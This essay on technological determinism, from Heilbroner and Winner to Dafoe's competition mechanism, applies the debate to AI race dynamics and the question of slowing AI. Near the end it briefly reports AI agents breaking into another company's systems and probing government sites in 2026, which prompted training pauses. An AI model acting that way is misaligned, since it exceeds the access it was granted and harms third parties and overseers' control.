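Heilbroner was more careful about the effects of technology than his reputation suggests. Steam-powered factories needed semi-skilled or unskilled workers who came to one place and kept to a strict timetable, and managers to supervise them. Craftsmen in the hand-mill era had worked at home or in small workshops, with varied hours. Technology therefore constrained how work was organised, but Heilbroner doubted that it determined who owned the factory, because the Soviet Union ran similar machinery under a different system. He thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written "industrial manager" instead of "industrial capitalist". He also quoted a warning from S. C. Gilfillan, who wrote about the sociology of invention, against crediting the typewriter with bringing women into offices, since Japan had women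 office workers but hardly used typewriters. Heilbroner called this qualified position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James.

He then listed objections to his own thesis. Only some societies encourage invention, and those that do can direct it, as the history of interchangeable parts shows. The system appeared first in France and then independently in England, but did not take hold in either country, for lack of government interest or a market. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and no guild traditions stood in the way. Even a useful machine may not sell, since labour-saving equipment has little appeal where labour is cheap.

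Heilbroner concluded that technological determinism is a problem of a particular historical period. Under a market system, thousands of separate firms decide what to invent and adopt, and everyone else experiences the result as an impersonal force. He expected this to continue until the public had far more control over technology than it had in 1967. On this account, which most of his critics could accept, technology seems autonomous because of the institutions around it, and different institutions could make it less so.

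### Bridges and buses

A technology can also have lasting social effects because somebody designed it to, as the political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). His best-known example was the low overpasses on Long Island's parkways. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, had them built too low for buses, Winner wrote, so that poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport could not easily reach the beaches. Winner also argued that some technologies require certain political arrangements whatever their designers want. An atomic bomb, for instance, needs a strict chain of command.

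The bridges became a standard teaching example. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges (1999) traced the story to two interviews in Robert Caro's biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*. One was with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who said Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. The other was with Lee Koppelman, a regional planner who had measured a bridge with a yardstick and found eleven feet of clearance at the kerb, where he expected fourteen. Joerges knew of no earlier evidence of Moses's intention.

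He also found an ordinary explanation for the low bridges. American parkways were long parks for pleasure driving, and the authorities barred trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles from nearly all of them, so there was little reason to pay for higher bridges. People could reach the beaches by other roads. Writers altered the story as they repeated it. One German version made Moses an architect and the parkways the only way to the sea. Winner also changed a detail. In a preface to the second edition of his book *The Whale and the Reactor*, he places the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, which according to Joerges was a separate motorway that Moses built beside the parkways to relieve congestion.

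Joerges showed that the evidence for Moses's motive was thin, but he did not rule it out, and he conceded that the story "could well have been so". In *Robert Moses and His Racist Parkway, Explained* (2017), the urban historian Thomas Campanella compared bridge heights and found that clearances on Moses's Southern State Parkway were noticeably lower than on similar, older parkways nearby. A general rule against commercial traffic would not explain that difference.

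A bridge is also harder to change than a rule. Officials who want to admit buses can repeal a ban in an afternoon, but they would have to rebuild some two hundred overpasses before the buses could get through. Winner's general argument depends only on the overpasses making an old policy expensive to reverse, not on why they were built low.

Joerges called the bridges the only immediately plausible case in Winner's essay of someone building a social aim into a design, but another of Winner's examples is plausible too. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II installed pneumatic moulding machines at his reaper works in Chicago. They made worse castings at a higher cost than skilled workers did, and McCormick gave them up after three years, by which time they had helped him break the moulders' union. The case counts against the claim that the more efficient technology always prevails. McCormick also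 used the machines to get his way, so they are hard to describe as technology beyond anyone's control.

### Technological momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes thought that determinists and their opponents were often describing the same system at different ages. In his thesis of technological momentum, he argued that people can shape a technical system fairly freely while it is young, but that it becomes harder to redirect as it grows. As it grows, it acquires factories, trained staff, suppliers, investors and customers, and many of the people involved would lose something if it changed course.

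Hughes developed the idea in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry. Before and during the First World War, BASF learned to make ammonia by combining gases at very high pressure, which took special steel, huge plants and engineers with rare skills. When demand fell after the war, the firm looked for other uses for its plants and skills, and applied high-pressure methods first to methanol and then to making petrol from coal. By the early 1930s cheap oil had made synthetic petrol a commercial failure, but IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, had invested too much to abandon it easily. In December 1933 the company reached an agreement with the new Nazi government that guaranteed a price and a market for the fuel. Hughes argued that the momentum of the technology helped draw the company towards the regime.

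At each stage in this history, identifiable people made decisions for reasons they could have stated. The constraint on them came from earlier decisions. Van de Poel makes a similar point when he groups momentum with "lock-in", in which people keep an established technology because switching is costly, and treats both as at least partly social explanations of why technology is hard to control. He also connects them with a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it has become hard to change.

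Hughes restated the momentum thesis in a chapter of Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), which also reprints Heilbroner's article. Most historians of technology could probably agree on the thesis, but it can be made to fit any outcome. If scholars judge whether a system had momentum by whether it resisted reform, momentum can't explain the resistance. To test the thesis, they would need to measure momentum beforehand, for example by the capital invested, the number of specialists whose careers depend on the system, or the number of other systems that rely on it, and then check whether systems that score higher on these measures change less.

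### Why "determinist" became an insult

Part of the reason is that many historians came to see their work as a correction to the determinism once promoted to the public. The guidebook to the 1933 world's fair in Chicago carried the motto "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms". Van de Poel cites Smith's account, in which the belief that technology governs human events had become dogma in the United States by the end of the nineteenth century, and advertising agencies then sold the public on the idea that the latest inventions meant social progress.

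Historians and sociologists also had professional reasons to reject determinism. A historian who has read a firm's letters and knows which rival products nearly succeeded suspects that anyone who calls the outcome inevitable doesn't know the records. The sociologists who began to study technology in the 1980s, with cases such as the bicycle, defined their approach largely by its opposition to determinism.

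The political objection may be the main reason "determinism" became a term of criticism. If technology has requirements that nobody can alter, voters have nothing to decide. In *Critical Constructivism*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg describes how people used the supposed "imperatives" of modern technology to argue that democratic control of the economy was impossible. He credits constructivist research with removing that argument by showing that alternative designs were available. Dotson (2015) treats determinism's antidemocratic slant as already recognised in his field. These political consequences are a good reason to examine a determinist claim closely, but they don't show that it is false.

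The stigma has also made determinism harder to discuss. Few scholars call themselves determinists, so they mostly use the word to describe others. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, observes that military historians have generally sidestepped the concept but can still fall into tacitly determinist explanations, above all when they write about "revolutions in military affairs".

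In a 2008 handbook chapter, *Technological Determinism Is Dead; Long Live Technological Determinism*, the sociologist Sally Wyatt objected to simply dismissing the idea. She distinguished four uses of it. Employers and politicians use justificatory determinism when they say a new technology leaves them no choice but to cut jobs. Scholars use descriptive determinism when they identify the belief in others and go no further. Researchers use methodological determinism when they start from a technology and look for its effects, as many of Wyatt's own colleagues do. Normative determinism, which is close to Bimber's sense of the word, concerns technology that has grown so large or complex that it escapes political accountability.

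Wyatt argued that technological determinism deserves study because so many people believe it. The belief can help to bring about what it predicts, as when a bank fails because its customers expect it to. If a manager tells his staff that computers have made their jobs obsolete, they may leave without protest even if he is wrong. Dotson continues this line of research by studying which social processes lead citizens to see a technology as obligatory or unavoidable. But the manager may be partly right if competitors will undersell him unless he cuts the jobs.

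### Dafoe's competition mechanism

In his 2015 paper *On Technological Determinism*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to rescue determinism as a serious theory. He first checked how scholars used the phrase "technological determinism". He searched for it on Google Scholar within three leading journals, *Science, Technology & Human Values*, *Social Studies of Science* and *Technology and Culture*, and reviewed the twenty highest-ranked references from each. He concluded that scholars use the term mainly to dismiss certain kinds of claim.

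Sixty references are enough to show a habit in these journals, but not how many historians hold determinist views. The search would miss anyone who explained events by technology without using the phrase, as Walton's military historians did. Google's ranking also favours highly cited works, and a well-known attack on determinism attracts more citations than a monograph that takes it for granted.

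Dafoe proposed a milder definition, under which a claim is determinist to the extent that it emphasises the autonomy of technology or its power to shape society. Determinism is then a matter of degree along two dimensions, so positions that look opposed can be compared. In Winner's example of the bridges, technology has a lot of power over society but no autonomy, because Moses chose the design. In Hughes's theory, technology gains autonomy as it ages. Heilbroner gives technology a fair amount of both, but only in Western society since about 1700. Dafoe also examines how some disputes depend on what "technology" includes. If it means only devices, the idea that technology drives history is easy to refute, since a device does nothing until people organise themselves to use it. If it also includes techniques and organisations, the idea is more plausible, but technology is no longer clearly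 distinct from society.

He then argued that determinist and constructivist findings can each be right under different conditions, the most important being the scale of analysis. A scholar who follows one design dispute for ten years sees people making choices that could have gone another way, while one who compares many societies over many centuries sees regularities that no individual chose. This pattern holds to some extent across historians' specialisms. Some business historians studying the rise of the modern corporation have given technology a determining role, while labour historians, who study what workers knew and did, have found much more room for choice.

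The early history of farming illustrates Dafoe's point. People in several parts of the world took up agriculture independently, and dense populations, cities and states followed in some of those places. This is better evidence of a large-scale pattern than simultaneous invention in nineteenth-century Europe, where inventors could read the same journals. At a finer scale, societies developed differently. The Incas ran a large empire without wheeled transport or a script like those of Eurasia, and people in ancient Mexico put wheels on small figurines but not, as far as anyone knows, on carts. Heilbroner had said much the same about the growth of scientific knowledge, where he saw parallels between cultures only in "broad outlines".

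Dafoe explained this pattern with what he called "military–economic adaptationism", the idea that military and economic competition limits which technologies, and which ways of using them, survive.

1. States, firms and other groups equip and organise themselves in different ways.
2. Some of these arrangements produce more wealth or more military power than others.
3. Groups with the stronger arrangements conquer their rivals, outsell them or outgrow them. Groups with weaker arrangements disappear, or copy the stronger ones in order to survive.
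4. Over time the arrangements that remain are mostly those that help a group to compete, whether or not people would otherwise have preferred them.

The spread of farming again fits this mechanism. Early farmers were often shorter and less healthy than the foragers around them, but an area of farmland could feed many more people, and farmers eventually prevailed through greater numbers. Change is quicker when a group copies its rivals under threat. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, its leaders debated what to do, overthrew the old government, and within a few decades had built railways, modern factories and a conscript army. They made real choices throughout, which is consistent with the mechanism, because it implies only that choices which leave a group too weak to withstand its rivals tend not to last.

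A made-up example shows why the length of the period studied matters. Suppose two ways of organising an economy start with equal shares of the world's output, and competition favours one by 3% a year. After t years its share will be 1.03^t / (1 + 1.03^t), or 57% after a decade and 95% after a century. A historian of the first decade would find the two systems coexisting and might reasonably attribute the small difference between them to local politics, while a historian of the whole century would find that one had almost replaced the other.

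The mechanism also implies where determinism should fail. Competition constrains people less if they have no strong rivals, if rivals can agree on limits and verify compliance, or if an arrangement brings only a small advantage. Historians can look for cases where competition was weak and check whether societies diverged, which makes the mechanism more useful than a general statement that technology drives history.

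The theory can be circular, a criticism also made of evolutionary explanations. If the only evidence that an arrangement was competitive is that it survived, its competitiveness can't explain its survival. A historian therefore needs a separate measure of advantage, such as output per worker or success in battle. She also has to account for rivals adopting several things at once. If a state copies its neighbour's artillery, tax system and uniforms together and then wins a war, the victory doesn't show which of them mattered.

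Dafoe presents his mechanism, military–economic adaptationism, as a special case of a broader theory, "sociotechnical selectionism", which can also include constructivist theories. In the bicycle case, the selection was done by riders, racers and makers with different ideas of what a bicycle was for, while in Dafoe's mechanism it is done by war and the market. The broader theory provides a useful common vocabulary, but it rules out very little, since almost any outcome is the result of some kind of selection. Military–economic adaptationism is the part worth testing, because evidence could more easily refute it.

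### Missile guidance

The mechanism should apply best to military rivalry, and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined an important case of this before Dafoe wrote, in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems. The first American intercontinental missiles were expected to miss their targets by a mile or more, while the MX missile of the 1980s was expected to land within roughly a hundred metres. MacKenzie argued against the view, held by many people including some opponents of the arms race, that this improvement was the natural course of the technology.

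The value of accuracy depends on the target. Analysts measured the threat that a warhead poses to a hardened target, such as a missile silo, with a formula:

K = Y^(2/3) / CEP²

Here Y is the explosive yield, and CEP ("circular error probable") is the radius within which half the warheads should fall. Halving the CEP multiplies K by four, the same gain as increasing the yield eightfold. Accuracy therefore matters a great deal for destroying silos but little for destroying a city, because a warhead that can wreck everything for miles around does not need to land within a hundred metres.

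The demand for accuracy therefore depended on strategy, and Americans disagreed about that. The US Air Force became interested in striking Soviet weapons. The Navy first justified its Polaris submarines as a means of retaliation against cities, and put less weight on accuracy. It later acquired a missile that could threaten hardened targets, Trident II, but only after supporters of that role had won a long argument inside the government. The services also differed in how they guided their missiles. The Air Force relied on inertial guidance, in which gyroscopes and accelerometers inside the missile track its motion, while the Navy later added a device that sighted a star.

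Even inertial guidance needed advocates. In the late 1940s some physicists doubted that it would work over long distances, because an instrument inside a closed box can't directly distinguish gravity from acceleration. Charles Stark Draper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent years building better gyroscopes, demonstrating them and persuading officers to want what he could supply. His customers' requirements and his laboratory's abilities developed together.

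MacKenzie's strongest evidence comes from similar instruments in civil aviation. Once a navigation system drifted by no more than about one nautical mile per hour, airlines had no reason to pay for more precision. They wanted cheaper and more reliable systems, and manufacturers worked on that. Since the same basic technology improved in different ways for different buyers, the trend toward accuracy can't have been inherent in the technology. MacKenzie compared such trends to self-fulfilling prophecies. Accuracy improved because engineers expected it to, set their targets accordingly, and feared that a competing team would get there first.

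Dafoe's mechanism explains things that MacKenzie's history mostly takes as given. The two superpowers had very different political systems, yet both built large missile forces and paid for them over several decades. A rivalry in which each side feared falling behind can explain that similarity, but an account of Draper's laboratory or the Navy's internal arguments can't. The mechanism explains the details less well, such as why the Air Force and the Navy wanted different things from their missiles for years while facing the same Soviet enemy.

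In the mechanism's simplest form, stronger arrangements defeat weaker ones, but these missiles have never been used in a war. American crews tested theirs mainly over the Pacific, and specialists argued about how well the results would apply to a flight over the North Pole. Rivalry put pressure on officials to improve their weapons, but they had to judge what counted as an improvement from tests, calculations and estimates of Soviet intentions, which left a good deal to negotiate.

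By the end of the 1980s the Navy had its accurate missile too, and Soviet missiles had also become more accurate, so a defender of Dafoe could reply that the variety MacKenzie found may have only delayed the same result. MacKenzie's evidence is also consistent with another explanation, that the advocates of attacking silos won a series of political contests they might have lost. Two rivals that went some forty years without fighting each other provide too little evidence to decide between these explanations. It would be easier to decide in a field with many competitors and frequent tests of strength, because one could see whether groups that resolved their internal arguments differently still ended up with the same machines.

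## Stating an AI safety argument without claiming that AI is inevitable

The AI safety argument starts with the claim that competition among companies and states keeps AI capabilities rising. This claim applies Dafoe's competition mechanism to a few rivals over a few years, so it holds only while those rivals threaten one another and can't agree to stop. Speakers in a hurry tend to leave out these conditions. Their listeners then hear that AI is coming whatever anyone does, which a historian may reject before considering whether the rivalry is real.

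### Where inevitability gets into AI writing

The commonest way in is the sentence "if we don't build it, someone else will". It is often a reasonable guess about a single company. Suppose that five companies could each build a certain system next year, and that each has an independent 50% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. If one company withdraws, the chance falls only to 94%. But if a law cuts every company's chance to 10%, it falls to 41%. The sentence therefore gives one company little reason to withdraw and tells a government almost nothing about whether to regulate all five. (Real companies also watch each other, so one withdrawal might slow the others down or spur them on.)

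Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complains that people who discuss AI strategy usually use "we" to mean the United States or the AI safety community, and give up when that group has no good options. She points out that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

Timelines can mislead in a similar way. "Human-level AI by 2030" sounds like a scheduled event, but any such date depends on how much investors spend, how many data centres officials approve and what regulators allow. Many forecasters have thought about these decisions, and they could avoid the misunderstanding by adding "if spending keeps growing at its present rate". "The path to AGI" is also misleading because it implies a single route. Developers choose between systems that act on their own and systems built for particular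 tasks, the alternative Gebru and Torres prefer.

Critics of the industry write this way too. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* discusses a video lecture that Senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025 under the title "AI could wipe out the working class". That title makes AI responsible for something employers would have to decide to do, although Sanders never uses the term "technological determinism".

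### The case for inevitability

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, openly defend inevitability. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people choose, as a stream flows around barriers to the valley floor. They expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that only assists them, because a worker with better tools can still clean only one room at a time, while a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

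Barnett and colleagues draw much of their evidence from simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France separately discovered the process that still supplies the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues quote the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that discoveries made only once were the exceptions that needed explaining. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, had already argued from such cases that if history ran again, roughly the same inventions would appear in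 roughly the same order.

Heilbroner also argued from simultaneous invention, but as noted earlier, it shows that a device was possible without showing that nothing else was. The list is also a biased sample, because it leaves out inventions that many people could have made but nobody did. Penicillin was nearly one of these. Grace recalls that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

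The cost of an invention also matters. Bell and Gray could each experiment with a small workshop, whereas training one of the most capable AI models requires a company that can pay for a vast number of specialised chips. Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power for GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. Although that gap was short, so few organisations could have trained the model that a government could have contacted all of them.

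Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can delay a technology, but maintain that nobody can forgo one that offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". They cite nuclear weapons, the industrial machinery whose designs smugglers took out of Britain despite an export ban, and the encryption software that the United States failed to contain in the 1990s. They also discuss two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They think regulators were able to restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas could supply energy instead. They concede that cloning is a better counterexample, but say that it would take decades to give any country an advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation.

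This narrower claim is close to the competition mechanism, and an AI safety researcher could defend it. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago objects that the claim is unfalsifiable, because whenever people give up a technology, defenders of the claim can say the technology's advantages weren't decisive. Dafoe's theory risks the same circularity, and the remedy is again to measure a technology's advantage separately from whether people adopted it, for example by what firms would pay for a system that did a given job.

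Drago, who co-founded Workshop Labs, also offers evidence that people can steer how technology develops. Renewable energy could not compete with fossil fuels at first, but governments subsidised it and engineers improved it until it could. He argues that people could do the same for AI that augments workers. The comparison supports his claim that people can influence the order in which technologies mature. However, solar panels sell because they produce the same electricity as a coal plant, and an employer who wants to cut his wage bill may not see AI that assists his staff as a substitute for AI that replaces them. Drago himself calls such steering difficult, and thinks the opportunity may close once many people have lost the income to buy tools that augment their work.

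He also notes that *The future of AI is already written* ends with an invitation to apply for jobs at Mechanize. If the outcome were fixed, he says, the company would not need to recruit anyone to bring it about. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because Barnett and colleagues want automation sooner and never claimed that its date was fixed. But that leaves the timing open, and if people can bring a technology forward by a decade, they can presumably also delay it by that long.

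Some who share their determinism still reject their conclusion. *Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described "technodeterminist", points out that they argue at length that technology determines how societies turn out but give almost no argument that full automation will turn out well. *Human agency at stake* accepts that automation is inevitable but argues that inequality, not automation itself, limits what people can choose. A person can therefore believe that technology's course is fixed and still care about the people it affects.

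The admission about delay is the most useful part of the exchange for AI safety. The fifth step of the argument is that safeguards should be in place before dangerous systems exist, which requires only enough time to build them. Grace describes a habit among people worried about AI of treating any temporary delay as no delay at all. Ten years could be plenty of time to finish testing a technology's safeguards, even if it would be worthless to someone who wanted to prevent the technology permanently.

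### Why AI safety advocates disagree about the race

AI safety advocates have never agreed on whether anyone can slow AI down. Grace reports that for years many people around her preferred trying to design a safe superintelligence to trying to stop an unsafe one from being built, because they thought stopping it was too ambitious. They feared that the most careful developers would slow down and leave the field to reckless ones, or that a campaign for regulation would turn AI researchers into enemies. Others, such as MIRI, call for a halt, which makes sense only if people can still choose one. The dispute can be bitter. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI. When he announced that he was leaving it for Mechanize, Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, called him "a traitor", Fortune reported.

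Grace uses a simple game to ask whether AI companies or states are in a race at all. In an ordinary arms race between two players, building a weapon costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is ten units. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds there is a 50% chance of destroying everything that both players own. On average, one player can now expect these results:

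| | The rival builds | The rival holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Hold off** | −10 | 0 |

Each player now does best by copying the other, so the two will hold off if both expect restraint and race if both expect a race.

Which game the players are in depends on *p*, the chance of destruction. A player who builds alone can expect 9 − 20*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 45%. Against a rival who builds, building brings −1 − 10*p* and holding off brings −10, so building is better as long as *p* is below 90%. Grace cites a survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. At that chance, with these payoffs, the game is an ordinary arms race.

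But Grace says she made up the payoffs, and extinction is presumably much worse than losing ten units. If the players count extinction as a loss of 100, building alone stops being worthwhile at about 8%, which is within the range the researchers gave. In a more detailed model, she finds conditions under which a player should put all its effort into safety even though its rival is racing, because the rival will use some of the safety work.

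These numbers show that a race depends partly on what the competitors believe about the danger and about each other, so evidence of danger could change their behaviour. It will have less effect on a competitor who distrusts the evidence or expects other people to bear most of the harm. The numbers cannot show what OpenAI or the Chinese government will do.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace argues that it is normal for people to slow valuable technologies for reasons of safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. In the 1970s biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed rules for them at the Asilomar conference. Restraint can also be a mistake. In another of Grace's examples, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s,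 though the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* applies a stricter test, counting a case only if somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology and gave it up because of harms that would fall mainly on others. *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) discusses case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. For geoengineering, AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

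Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has gathered the largest collection, with about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment. They range from weather weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet computer network that officials cancelled. Maas warns that many of them need much more investigation. Governments cancel projects because they cost too much, don't work or use money that a rival ministry wants. Such decisions don't show that anyone would give up a technology that worked.

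These cases refute the claim that people always build what is valuable, but fewer of them bear on competition. A country that cooled the planet would cool it for its rivals too, so geoengineering offers little competitive advantage. The strep A ban applied to every company that wanted to run trials in the United States, so none fell behind a competitor that ignored it. Nuclear weapons are harder to explain if competition drives development. They offer an enormous military advantage, yet most of the thirty-odd programmes that states began or considered ended without a bomb. Some of those states could rely on an ally's weapons, so a historian would need to compare them with states that had no such protection.

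AI also lacks some features that made restraint easier with earlier technologies. When a government cancelled an atomic aircraft, the project had earned no money and might never have flown, whereas AI companies sell each model while they train the next.

In *No True Scotland*, Maas worries about the opposite error, in which determinists discard every inconvenient case. When he points to past societies that took unusual technological paths, people tell him that those societies don't count because they weren't really technological civilisations. These people might mean a society with pyramids, roads and a standing army, but if they define civilisations by the technologies they share, it is circular to say that all civilisations came to share them. They might mean a society that left great works behind. Maas answers with the Kushan empire's second-century wooden towers, which were perhaps 400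 to 700 feet tall and burned down completely after lightning strikes. Or they might count only the societies that led to the industrial revolution, but scholars still disagree about whether that revolution depended on coal, printing, population or something else, so they can't say which earlier inventions mattered to it.

Maas proposes to include such cases and weigh each on its merits. This sensibly guards against a theory that nothing could refute, but it makes the weighing more important. Cahokia, a large hierarchical society in North America that had no writing, shows that people can organise a city in more than one way. It is much weaker evidence about whether Google can wait for Anthropic without serious loss. A researcher speaking to historians would do better to present two cases he knows well, in which close rivals gave up a large advantage, than a list of 160.

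### Can people forget how to build something?

People who say "you can't put the genie back in the bottle" assume that knowledge is never lost once gained. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) disputes this for nuclear weapons, the technology to which people most often apply the saying. The paper distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire by practice or from someone who already has it. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't write instructions that would teach someone else to ride. If designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, that knowledge would be lost if design work stopped for so long that the designers retired without successors.

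Their evidence came from the history of bomb programmes and from interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of the research, recounts that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. With Stalin's full support, Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

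Some of the Soviet delay came from having to produce plutonium in a country ruined by war, so the four years don't measure tacit knowledge alone. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the study, also concedes that a later team would know that a bomb is possible and roughly how hard it is to make, and could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons. He adds that someone content with a crude device might find a simpler route. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore use "uninvented" to mean that a successor would have to redo much of the work of invention. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the idea from skills to the whole weapons complex, including its materials, its institutions and what the weapons mean to people.

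The idea transfers to AI only in part. A trained model is a file, and anyone with a copy and the right computers can run it without knowing how to train another. Developers have already published many such files. Training is the part that requires tacit knowledge. Drago mentions that Meta offered a single researcher a billion dollars, was refused, and reportedly had to add half a billion more, which suggests that published papers don't contain everything worth knowing. In a long halt, the world could therefore lose some of its ability to build better models while continuing to use existing ones. That loss would become less likely if AI systems learned to do the research themselves, as the second step of the AI safety argument suggests, because a company could then store the skill along with the model.

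### Slowing down in 2026

Companies and governments have made several decisions this year about whether to slow AI down, and these allow a rough test of the competition mechanism. In its simplest form, the mechanism implies that a company with close rivals won't stop alone for long and will promise sacrifices only if its rivals do too, and that governments will be reluctant to hold back their own companies.

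In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The mechanism would lead us to expect this change, and the policy's reference to competitors makes other explanations less likely.

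The length of the summer's pauses is weak evidence that competition ended them. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Both pauses were partial and short, as the mechanism predicts, but they would have looked the same if engineers had simply fixed what was wrong.

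In late September OpenAI went further. The Associated Press reported that it had paused training and other work with its most capable models, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had cancelled a public release planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Anthropic launched a new model that same month, so OpenAI gave up ground to a close rival, which the simple form of the mechanism did not predict. A defender of the mechanism might reply that losing control of its products hurts a company's business, so OpenAI was still competing. That may well be right, but next time the prediction has to include it. By 7 October the pause was less than two weeks old, so nobody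 could yet tell how long a company can sustain one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and seek cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). This fits the mechanism, since a company can admit evaluators without falling far behind but can't slow down alone without risking its position. The two men's statements are also awkward for anyone who says that nobody can slow AI, because two of the people best placed to know have said that the industry should. They have given up little so far by making these statements,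 and a historian will want to see whether they accept binding limits.

President Trump refused to slow AI down, saying in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and later vowing never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). A government would say this if it were in a race, wanted economic growth or disliked regulation, so the refusal doesn't show its motive. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States and China agreed in the same week to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the subject. These talks don't limit anything yet, but rivals have to talk before they can verify each other's restraint.

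Rivalry seems to explain what these companies were willing to promise better than it explains when they stopped. They stopped when their own systems did something that alarmed them. An AI safety researcher should include this in the account of step 1, because alarm gives companies a reason to slow down that doesn't depend on altruism. But that reason may come too late if the first alarming event is irreversible.

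### Restating the claim

A researcher can usually turn a claim of inevitability into a testable one by answering four questions.

1. **Who are the actors?** "The industry" and "humanity" can't decide anything. He should name the companies or states whose decisions matter over the period he has in mind, and include Chinese developers if his argument depends on them.
2. **What pressure are they under?** A company may fear losing customers, investors or staff, and a government may fear a rival's weapons. These fears call for different evidence, such as sales figures after a delayed launch or the reasons officials gave in private.
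3. **When does the pressure hold?** He should say how close the rivals are, how much they would gain by being first, and whether each can check that the others have stopped.
4. **What would weaken it?** Possible answers include a law that covers every competitor, a reliable way to verify a pause, an accident that frightens customers, or evidence that the system would harm its own builder.

Before he does this, he might write: "AI capabilities will keep rising, because if one laboratory stops, another will take its place."

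Afterwards he might write: "Before the end of 2027, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are each unlikely to stop training more capable models for longer than six months, because each expects to lose customers and investors to the others if it does. A law that bound all three, or a pause they could verify, would make a longer stop much more likely."

The second sentence is clumsier, and he could lose the bet. It also changes what he can ask for. The first leaves safeguards as the only hope, while the second includes two ways to gain time to build them. He should drop any version that requires every company on earth to behave the same way forever, since the five steps never depended on that.

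The historian should then give him an answer of the same kind. She may be right that people make technologies and could make them differently, but it doesn't follow that these three companies will. If she doubts his forecast, she should say which of them she expects to stop, for how long, and what will keep the other two from taking its customers.

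## How fast AI capability becomes social change

Historians of technology are likely to question the AI safety argument's inference from what AI systems can do (step 3) to how much influence they have (step 4), even if AI speeds up AI research (step 2). Competition may explain why companies keep building more capable systems, but not how soon those systems change anything outside the companies. In the cases these historians know best, it took decades for a working device to change society.

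### The normal technology thesis

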